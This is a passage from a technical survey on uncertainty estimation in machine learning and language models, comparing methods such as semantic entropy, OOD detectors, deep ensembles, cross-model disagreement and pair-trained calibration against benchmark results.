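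If all questions had the same number of right answers, a uniform loss of confidence wouldn't affect the ranking. Mixing questions with different numbers of right answers makes the ranking worse, because correct answers to questions with six valid answers then look less reliable than wrong answers to other questions. In MACE, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.789 on single-answer questions and 0.725 on the full mixture.

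These declines are much smaller than the one from 0.80 to 0.52. The studies used different models and questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but their different definitions of success probably account for much of the difference. A model that always says "oxygen" succeeds if the test measures correctness, but not if it measures the gap.

Testing the scores against correctness doesn't always give a milder result, though. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues reused MAQA* with a small text encoder. Semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.74 on the least ambiguous questions to 0.52 on the most ambiguous.

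Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the poor result for iterative prompting. A small network trained to predict Qwen3-14B's errors from that score alone had a PRR of 0.014 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.421 for a network that used semantic entropy. They also estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so the dataset that Tomov and colleagues used as their unambiguous case contains some ambiguity. Removing those questions would probably raise the TriviaQA results further, so the contrast still holds.

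Their experiments also suggest that a model's activations may contain information about ambiguity that the uncertainty scores lack. On AmbigQA, where people labelled which questions were ambiguous, Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified those questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for the scores. On TriviaQA, where another language model supplied the labels, the activations did no better than the scores.

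### Methods designed for several answers

Two answers can differ in meaning and still be compatible, or one can imply the other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) therefore replaces the groups used in semantic entropy with a graph of logical relations. This helps if a model answers both "a diabetes drug" and "metformin", because the second implies the first. But if a model is unsure whether to translate a word as "head" or "tail", its answers are mutually exclusive, and so are the two outcomes of a coin toss. Logical relations alone therefore don't show which uncertainty comes from ignorance.

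The MACE paper proposes adding up the model's probabilities for all its sampled answers. If two headache drugs each have a probability of 0.45, the confidence is 0.9 instead of 0.45. On the full mixture of questions, this raised the AUROC to 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement between samples, without reducing it on single-answer questions. The sum is informative because a model without the relevant knowledge often spreads its probability over many answers, so the sampled ones account for less of the total. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this information and makes the AUROC exactly 0.5.

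The impossibility result still applies to this method. A model that splits its probability evenly between "head" and "tail" for *kichwa*, when only one is correct, gives the two answers a total probability of 1, the same total it would give two equally good headache drugs. The gain in AUROC reflects how models usually behave when they lack knowledge, so the method can't detect missing knowledge in every case.

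Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, use information that p doesn't contain. They ask the model 20 times for a probability distribution instead of a single answer. They then compute the score with the mutual information formula, using these stated distributions in place of different models' predictions. The score is 0 if the model always states 50/50 for a coin, and positive if it sometimes favours "head" and sometimes "tail" for *kichwa*.

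On the MAQA questions, this score ranked the gaps better on average than the alternatives tested, including semantic entropy. But the average of the stated distributions was far from the estimated truth, and the mean gap ranged from 5.0 to 10.4 nats across the four models. The method also detects ignorance only when the model's stated distributions vary. If the model states 50/50 for *kichwa* every time, the score is 0 despite the model's ignorance.

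### What this means for noise, dataset variances and last layers

Tomov and colleagues didn't test activation noise, variances computed from a dataset or perturbations of the last layer. These methods measure how predictions change. p doesn't contain that information, so the impossibility proof doesn't directly rule them out.

It does apply to Liu and colleagues' noise-injection score, because the entropy of their ten answers estimates a function of the altered models' average prediction. The score therefore can't distinguish an average that matches the truth from one that is far off.

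Methods that compute mutual information use the individual predictions as well as their average. Tomov and colleagues prove only that high mutual information can occur when the gap is 0, as it did for the two contradictory models of a coin. This shows that false alarms are possible, but not that they are common. If the true distribution were a random draw from the posterior, the expected gap would equal the mutual information, however ambiguous the question. The score of 0.51 for three models on MAQA* is therefore evidence against treating those models as a posterior, and doesn't show that mutual information must fail on ambiguous questions.

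For two answers and small perturbations, the mutual information from the post hoc methods is roughly p(1 − p)v/2, as with GAPA, where v is the variance of the log-odds. If v is about the same for every question, the score depends only on p, and the impossibility proof applies again. A 50/50 split between two good drugs would then get the same score as a 50/50 split over *kichwa*. For the score to separate these cases, v would have to be larger when the model lacks knowledge, and neither a fixed noise level nor a dataset's variance is designed to ensure that. A test of whether this happens anyway would compare v on questions whose answers a model knows well with v on questions about unfamiliar facts, holding p equal.

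## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs show that a score measures ignorance?

The true answer distribution is rarely available, so researchers often validate epistemic scores on unfamiliar inputs instead. They give a model some inputs that resemble its training data and some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from a different dataset. They then use AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two groups. *probly* gives the usual reasoning that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the typical case of ignorance, so a good epistemic score should be higher on it.

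A model may know the answer to an unfamiliar question, or not know the answer to a familiar kind of question, but this reasoning assumes that neither happens. A model that knows that the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" could probably answer a question about it typed in capitals with hyphens between all the letters, even if it had never seen text like that. And a model trained on thousands of questions about Swahili vocabulary would find the wording of the *kichwa* question familiar, but might never have seen *kichwa* translated.

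A score can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If the OOD texts happen to contain more commas, counting commas will give a high AUROC.

### Distance from the training features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the standard detectors don't even measure unfamiliarity properly. They tested mostly image classifiers, whose training data are known.

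Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

minimum over classes c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here φ is the new input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance gives differences between φ and μ_c more weight in directions where the training features vary little. A difference of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction with variance 4, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.01.

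Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The last-layer posterior failed for the same reason in the earlier example, where the lower layers gave Swahili and Spanish words the same features.

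To estimate how much of the error would be common to all feature-based detectors, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and OOD images, then tested it on new images from both groups. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. The researchers call these errors irreducible, but they are a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that the oracle missed. Even with features from the largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was over 5% on the hardest dataset.

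The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses every feature, including many that don't help. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but finding them required the OOD images. The best directions for one OOD dataset also made detection worse on others, so there is no single correct sense in which an input is "far" from the training data.

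Modelling the training data more accurately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs are numbers drawn from Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Using low density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar numbers badly, but it gives larger numbers lower densities, and its AUROC is about 0.921. Li and colleagues, who devised this example, found the same conflict in ImageNet features. As they replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one, the model fitted the familiar images less well but detected the unfamiliar ones better.

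Low density doesn't imply ignorance either. In another of their examples, the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density score then makes every dog look more unusual than any cat, even if the classifier has learned to recognize all the dogs.

### Confidence about the known labels

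Other detectors use the classifier's output, such as its highest probability or its entropy. These scores measure uncertainty about which of the classifier's labels to choose. That uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. The classifiers were much less confident about these photographs than about other familiar images, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match none of their labels, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models and three datasets of unfamiliar images, when the threshold on the highest probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

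The paper reports a similar result for BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set in the same way, BART's confidence scores accepted 95% to 96% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is about the share that random scores would accept.

But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may know many of the answers. Its confidence could therefore be justified as a measure of how little it is ignorant of, even though it fails to show that the dataset is new. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to handle unfamiliar inputs well, not just flag them. For example, a system trained on handwritten digits may have to read typed ones.

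The two aims can even conflict. The researchers trained one network to be unsure about a large set of outlier images. It became better at detecting most new kinds of image, which is an improvement by the usual test of uncertainty. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, which it should have been able to recognise.

### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with enough data?

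Li and colleagues extend their criticism to Bayesian methods and ensembles. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would therefore fail to detect them. In an experiment, they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to a single model's.

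The general argument is too strong, because the posterior shrinks only in directions that the training data constrain. In the earlier linear example, training on a million questions about coins would not change the variance of the Swahili weight. A posterior over a whole network could likewise remain wide for unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data the network was trained on. The experiment used a single linear layer with three outputs on top of fixed features. The training images probably varied in most directions of those features, so we would expect the posterior to collapse in this case.

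A weaker version of the argument is still correct. If a classifier's only labels are "airplane", "dog" and "truck", it can't label a cat correctly, however much data it has about those three classes. Its posterior describes uncertainty about which of the three labels is correct, but none of them is correct for a cat. Such a classifier can have little epistemic uncertainty about its labels and still mislabel every cat.

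The main published response, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), extends the criticism. It also finds a large gap between oracles and ordinary detectors, and confirms that a cruder covariance can improve detection. It adds that one widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data in its OOD set. One detector had performed well below chance because it correctly scored that class as familiar. Correcting the error raised its AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

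### What ImageNet results say about the label

The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* compares 24 methods on the same task, so it can show whether methods that succeed at OOD detection also do well on other tests. The methods start from a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The benchmark's "near" OOD images resemble ImageNet classes, while the "far" ones are textures and photographs of plants and animals. In a separate test called selective prediction, the model discards a growing share of its answers, starting with the most uncertain, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining answers, averaged over those shares. The table shows four of the methods.

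| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |

The deep ensemble was clearly better than the single model at detecting far OOD images, but only slightly better at detecting near ones and at selective prediction. The single model was harder to beat at selective prediction, where only six of the other 23 methods did better. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble at detecting far OOD images but did worse than the single model at selective prediction. So a method can be good at detecting new kinds of image without being good at detecting its own errors on familiar ones.

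Part of this difference comes from the benchmark's design, which ranks images by total uncertainty for selective prediction but by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. The selective-prediction result also depends on the classifier's accuracy.

Temperature scaling only rescales the logits of one model, so its mutual information is always zero, and according to the paper, calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Yet it beat the deep ensemble at detecting near OOD images and achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far ones. If a method with no epistemic component can do this well, a high AUROC for OOD detection can't establish that a score is epistemic.

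The choice of formula also affected the results more than in Sale and colleagues' experiments, where variance and mutual information gave almost the same AUROC. On NINCO, one of the near OOD datasets, the same deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 with mutual information and 0.787 with the variance-based score. This choice hardly affected selective prediction. A third formula, which counts only disagreement about the most likely label, did much worse at OOD detection because ensemble members usually agree on that label for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

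Active learning is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, since it tests whether labelling the chosen examples helps the model learn. On one dataset of synthetic tables, *probly* measured the model's average accuracy as it received more labels. A deep ensemble averaged 78.3% when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose them by total uncertainty. A single model given randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the two ensemble scores did equally well, and both beat random selection. The researchers suggest that the estimates may be at fault, rather than the principle of choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty. Either way, the method that did well at detecting unfamiliar photographs did not reliably find the examples from which a model would learn most.

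### Which questions are unfamiliar to a language model?

It's often unclear which inputs are OOD for a language model. Vashurin and colleagues note that the training sets are vast and often undisclosed, so they tested their epistemic term on images. Even there, when they hid only a small part of each image, the epistemic term detected OOD inputs no better than the term for residual aleatoric uncertainty (0.856 compared with 0.861). When they hid much more, the epistemic term was clearly better (0.640 compared with 0.459).

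One solution is to invent the subject matter. The ALCUNA dataset contains questions about artificial organisms built from the attributes of real ones. One question is about the latitude of "Cliteulata"'s habitat. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar and colleagues, 2025) used ALCUNA to compare 12 uncertainty scores for Llama-2-7b-chat. For familiar inputs, it used CoQA and bAbIQA, in which the model answers questions about a short passage.

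They conclude that two kinds of score work best on unfamiliar questions and capture epistemic uncertainty: density-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. Their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows each score's prediction rejection ratio on ALCUNA, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. The columns differ by whether two other language models or people graded the model's answers.

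| Score | Graded by Gemma | Graded by Vicuna | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.414 | 0.479 | 0.334 |
| P(True) | −0.032 | −0.752 | 0.334 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.313 | −0.499 | 0.647 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.131 | −0.163 | 0.711 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the 12 scores when either language model graded the answers. When humans graded them, mean token entropy was best, and only one score did worse than the Mahalanobis distance and P(True). P(True) was the worst score when Vicuna graded the answers. According to the paper, the Mahalanobis distance still isn't effective on ALCUNA, though it ranks higher among the 12 there than on the familiar datasets.

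The comparison also doesn't test whether scores are higher on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. It ranks answers within each dataset. On ALCUNA, "I don't know" gets the highest grade, so a score does well if it is low for these refusals and high for made-up answers, although the model is equally ignorant in both cases.

The datasets also don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues treat errors on CoQA and bAbIQA as aleatoric, but the passages generally determine the answers, so the errors come mostly from poor reading rather than chance. The familiar questions also come with a passage while the ALCUNA questions don't, and that difference alone could change the ranking of the scores.

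### Borrowing detectors from image classification

The group that proposed noise injection has since adapted two OOD detectors to find wrong answers from language models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each token as a choice among classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. One of their scores, called NCI, measures how closely the last layer's features point in the direction of the chosen token's weights. The other, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move before a different token became the most probable. For the chosen token a and an alternative b, this distance is

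(logit of a − logit of b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where w_a and w_b are the tokens' weight vectors in the last layer. The method divides the distance by the length of the feature vector, measured from the average training feature, then averages over alternatives and over the tokens of the answer. A small result means high uncertainty.

The average training feature was the only part of either score that depended on the training data, but Liu and colleagues had no practical way to compute it for a language model. They replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, which is zero for Llama-3.2-3B. On the commonsense questions in CSQA, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute and 0.628 with an average from the CSQA training set. So the version that worked better had no information about which inputs were familiar, except what the model's weights contain.

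Both scores detect errors reasonably well. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, their AUROCs on three sets of reasoning questions ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and they usually beat the alternatives, including semantic entropy computed from three samples. The researchers say the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are short. So, like noise injection, the method may help least where errors are most likely to come from missing facts.

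The formula for fDBD shows why its success at detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty. Its numerator is the log-odds between two tokens. For a fair coin, the log-odds are 0, so the distance is 0 and the score indicates maximum uncertainty. If the model wrongly assigns 99% probability to "tail" as the meaning of *kichwa*, the log-odds are 4.6 and the score indicates little uncertainty.

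Liu and colleagues now describe noise injection, their earlier method, as an indirect way to probe how close an answer is to a decision boundary, which fDBD measures directly. This description fits the sensitivity formula better than their original one, which treated noise injection as sampling from a posterior, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what the model has learned.

Other work suggests that scores based on the geometry of activations partly reflect the kind of task. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) found that many of these scores change substantially between subjects, such as between mathematics and other questions. When the test mixed several subjects, adjusting for the subject raised AUROC by 34 points, so the differences between subjects had obscured which answers were wrong.

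*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports a limit that such an adjustment can't remove. The angles between the vectors representing the texts didn't distinguish correct answers from answers that used the right concepts but got a fact wrong. For example, an answer that named the wrong river in the right country would be false, but everything else about it would be familiar.

### Separating unfamiliar from unknown

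A better test would vary familiarity and knowledge separately. Suppose researchers write many documents about an invented town. The documents repeatedly name the mayor but never give the year the town was founded. After training a model on them, the researchers could ask four kinds of question:

| | The model has learned the answer | The model has not learned the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Who is the mayor? | When was the town founded? |
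| Unfamiliar input | Who is the mayor, asked in a strange format | Who is the mayor of a town that appears in no document? |

The usual OOD test compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so a measure of unfamiliarity and a measure of ignorance would both pass. Comparing the other two cells would distinguish them, because a measure of unfamiliarity would be low for the founding year and high for the strangely formatted question, and a measure of ignorance would be the reverse. Researchers would need to check that the model still answers the strangely formatted question correctly, since otherwise that question belongs in the other column.

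The researchers should also ask these questions before training, as in the earlier test for noise injection. The founding year then serves as a control, because its score should stay high while the score for the mayor's name falls. Because training can make a model more confident in general, the researchers could also randomly leave some towns out of the documents and measure how much the scores for those towns fall.

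Predictive entropy could pass all of these tests because every question has one right answer. The tests therefore also need random events, like those in the earlier test. The documents could describe one, such as a daily draw that makes the town's flag red or blue with equal probability.

For a method such as GAPA, the reference dataset must stay the same throughout, because adding the town documents to the cache would itself lower the variances.

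## What do several trained models, or extra training, add?

The most direct way to find out whether other plausible models would answer a question differently is to train some of them. This takes far more compute than adding noise to a trained model, so researchers often use the results to evaluate methods that need less compute. Other approaches compare existing models or collect a second answer to each training question.

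### What an ensemble disagrees about

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that have the same design and training data but differ in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The members' disagreement therefore leaves out the uncertainty that comes from training on one particular sample of data, since a different sample would also have produced different networks.

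*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures both sources. It imitates new samples of data by giving each training example a random weight, then trains several networks on each reweighted dataset. The mutual information of all these networks is the sum of two parts:

- data part = H(overall average) − average over datasets of H(dataset's average)
- training part = average over datasets of [H(dataset's average) − average H of its networks]

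Suppose two networks trained on one dataset give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and two trained on another give 0.7 and 0.1. The averages for the two datasets, 0.6 and 0.4, are close together, so the data part is 0.020 nats. Networks trained on the same dataset differ much more, so the training part is 0.205 nats.

The paper's comparison used 25 reweighted datasets and 25 networks for each dataset, except on ImageNet, where it used ten datasets and ten networks for each. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across the test cases.

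| Task | Data part ÷ training part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Randomness in training contributed more than the data in every task. The data's relative contribution was largest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. An ordinary ensemble, trained on the original data alone, reproduced most of the contribution from training randomness and ranked test cases in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.94 to 0.97).

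The paper concludes that ensembles capture most of an estimate that provably approaches Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate. But the proof assumes that training finds the best weights for each dataset and that the data determine those weights uniquely, which the paper acknowledges may be unrealistic for deep networks. Under these assumptions, random choices in training would have no effect, so the training part would be 0 and all the mutual information would come from the data part. In the experiments, most of the estimate came from the training part, so the proof doesn't show that the part ensembles measure approximates mutual information.

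Training randomness still fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty in one respect, because a better model could reduce it. Averaging more networks makes the prediction depend less on any one training run. But averaging requires no new data, so disagreement among the networks doesn't only reflect missing data.

Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on a function that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Even with plenty of data, the networks failed to fit one of the rapidly varying stretches, yet they made similar predictions there and the estimated uncertainty was low. Tomov and colleagues found that the mutual information of three language models ranked the gaps on ambiguous questions no better than chance.

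An ensemble of adapters takes less compute because all its members share one pretrained model. Disagreement among the members can show how much the result of fine-tuning depends on chance but, like an adapter's posterior, it leaves out gaps from pre-training. The networks in the news test above were also all fine-tuned copies of one model, TinyBERT, which has 14.5 million weights, so the test's figure of 0.37 does not measure how different pre-training would have changed the answers.

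### Comparing models from different developers

Training even one more large language model is expensive, and ensembles of adapters also add considerable cost. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 workshop paper, therefore uses models that other developers have already trained. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, develop the method further. It needs only the text of the answers:

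- own-answer term = 1 − average similarity between two of the model's own answers
- total = 1 − average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model
- between-model term = total − own-answer term

The paper calls the own-answer term aleatoric and the between-model term epistemic. It measures the similarity of two answers by the angle between their vectors from a separate embedding model. For simplicity, suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If a model always translates *kichwa* as "tail" and the other models always say "head", the own-answer term is 0 and the between-model term is 1, so the method detects a confident error that repeated sampling from one model would miss.

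The between-model term can fail when the model's uncertainty shows in its own answers. Suppose that, when asked what *kichwa* means, the model says "head" half the time and "tail" half the time, while the others always say "head". The own-answer term and the total are both 0.5, so the between-model term is 0. It would also be 0 if every model split its answers equally for a fair coin. The formula contains only half of a standard distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy. The missing half depends on how consistent the other models are with one another, and including it would give 0.5 for *kichwa* and 0 for the coin.

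Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks, using 100 prompts per task. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Own-answer term | Between-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
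| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The gains were largest on the first three tasks, but two of those results rest on few errors, because the models got 91% to 97% of the translations and 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions right. Mistral-7B's AUROC on CoQA rose from 0.46 to 0.82, but it made only about five errors on 100 prompts. HotpotQA gives firmer evidence, since the models got 29% to 42% of its questions wrong.

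The between-model term also helped identify confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own-answer terms, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using the total instead of the own-answer term raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More samples from one model were a poor substitute, since going from five to 20 on TriviaQA raised the own-answer AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06.

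The term works best when correct models give similar answers and wrong models give different ones. Across the datasets, its AUROC was higher where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). Where many answers are valid, models may disagree without any of them lacking the relevant knowledge. On AmbigQA, the term's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The method therefore fails the test that a score should not rise merely because several answers are valid.

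It also depends on the models making different mistakes, and Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can hide epistemic uncertainty. They attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to the variety of valid answers to its questions, but misconceptions shared by the models could also explain it.

In another experiment, relevant to noise injection, the researchers replaced the other developers' models with noisy copies of the model under test. The noisy copies sometimes improved on the own-answer term, but the gains were smaller overall than with different models. Noisy copies share most of the original's knowledge and mistakes, whereas another developer's model may answer correctly. The cross-model score is therefore closer to an estimate of the gap, with the other models as a proxy for the truth, than to a model's own posterior spread.

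### Can small models imitate an ensemble?

Some systems speed up a large model by pairing it with a small "draft" model, which proposes tokens for the large one to check. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty. They fine-tune the drafts on different parts of a set of answers generated by the large model, then compute, for each token,

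mutual information among the drafts + KL(drafts' average ‖ large model's average)

The average for the large model should cover its whole posterior. Another model, trained to imitate many noisy copies of the large one, estimates this average.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the large model and six draft models of 3 billion weights each, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.917 with the reference values on GSM8K. Drafts with 1 billion weights reached 0.895. But the reference values came from three copies of Llama-3.1-8B with random noise added to their weights. The match therefore shows that small models can predict the effects of noise, but not that they can predict how independently trained models would disagree.

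The drafts also correlated well with the reference before this training (0.878 for the larger drafts and 0.819 for the smaller ones). Training barely changed their error detection (AUROC 0.785 before and 0.784 after). *TokUR*, which adds noise to the large model itself, scored 0.782. One explanation is that all these scores mainly track which tokens are hard to predict.

Another problem is that the second term of the formula can be large when only the drafts are uncertain. Suppose the large model correctly gives "head" a probability of 99%, while every draft gives "head" and "tail" 50% each. The drafts' predictions are identical, so the first term is 0, but the second is about 1.61 nats. The formula would therefore greatly overstate the large model's uncertainty.

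### Signals from mixture-of-experts layers

Many recent language models contain a kind of ensemble within each layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, the "experts", and combines their outputs. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) measures how evenly the router spreads probability across the experts, how similar the chosen experts' outputs are, and which experts the model uses across an answer. The paper treats these signals as proxies for epistemic uncertainty, citing work on images in which disagreement among experts resembled disagreement in an ensemble.

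Their detector, InnerExpert, feeds a classifier these signals and others that any language model provides. Its best version detected wrong answers with average AUROCs of 0.882 for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, and 0.912 for Gemma-4-26B. These are good results, but the classifier learned from answers that another language model had marked as right or wrong, so it can use anything that correlates with errors, whether or not that reflects the model's ignorance.

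The case for the epistemic label is weak when judged by the four tests:

1. The experiments don't compare the signals before and after the model learns a fact. There is also little reason to expect them to fall. Experts specialise in different tokens and aren't rival models of the same data, so their outputs can differ however much the model knows.

2. The experiments grade answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether the signals rise merely because several answers are valid.

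3. The results on confident errors are mixed. On TruthfulQA, the detector's AUROC was 0.974 for Gemma, compared with 0.597 for semantic entropy, but for OLMoE semantic entropy did better (0.877 compared with 0.825).

4. The signals come from the current input, but the classifier learns what they mean by comparing different inputs. In training, each question appeared once with supporting text and once without, and answers without it were more likely to be wrong. The classifier could have learned partly to recognise whether the prompt contained such text. This can't explain everything, since the detector also worked on three datasets that never supplied it.

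The individual signals are also inconsistent. The entropy of the router's choices had an AUROC of 0.565 for OLMoE and 0.327 for Gemma, so on Gemma higher entropy tended to accompany correct answers. Fonseca and colleagues concede in an appendix that the theoretical link between internal disagreement and distance from the truth "is broken for misspecified models such as LLMs".

### Training on pairs of answers

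Johnson and colleagues change the training data instead of the number of models. They collect two independent answers to each question and train one model to predict both. The model is given the first answer when it predicts the second, and they call using that answer cheating. If the model's probabilities already match the true ones, the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second.

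Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. As in the earlier comparison of a coin with *kichwa*, a first "yes" should leave this at 0.5 if each answer reports a separate toss of a fair coin, and raise it to 1 if the answers report a fixed fact that everyone asked knows. The score is

V = p(yes) × [p(yes after one "yes") − p(yes)]

| Question | p(yes) | p(yes) after one "yes" | V |
|---|---|---|---|
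| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True probability is either 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Fixed fact | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

In each row, V equals the variance of the true probability, given the model's information. The same reasoning works when a question has several valid answers. If a model's information already includes how doctors divide between two diabetes drugs, adding one doctor's choice shouldn't change its prediction, so V is 0. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the model's first prediction doesn't determine what it would predict given a second source.

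The procedure resembles iterative prompting, and in both methods the added answer is the model's own guess when the system is in use. Unlike iterative prompting, pair training penalises the model for copying an answer when copying doesn't help predict the next one.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one, taken over the inputs that the model fails to distinguish. The result assumes nothing about how the answers arise, so it holds even when the model fits the data badly, the case in which the ensemble in their test failed.

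*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number of answers, k. Its example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. With one label per X-ray, half the labels are "yes" whether every X-ray is ambiguous or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't. Two independent labels per X-ray distinguish these situations, because they disagree half the time on ambiguous X-rays and never on clear ones.

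The model predicts a distribution over possible true probabilities. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same prediction, this distribution matches the actual distribution of true probabilities. The expected entropy then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and the mutual information measures how much their true distributions differ. The error in the match shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of answers per input, but two answers are enough if squared error replaces entropy.

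The guarantee holds on average over a group of questions, but not for each question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% on every question in a group, where half the questions are about fair coins and half are about fixed facts, and it can't distinguish the two kinds. A calibrated split assigns 0.347 nats of aleatoric and 0.347 nats of epistemic uncertainty to every question. These values are correct as averages for the group, but they overstate epistemic uncertainty for each coin question and understate it for each factual one.

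One version of the method is post hoc. It groups inputs by an existing model's predictions and uses k new answers per input to learn the distribution for each group. The number of inputs needed grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. When k is 2, that power is 16 for four possible answers and a million for a thousand, so the method is much easier to apply to multiple-choice questions than to free text.

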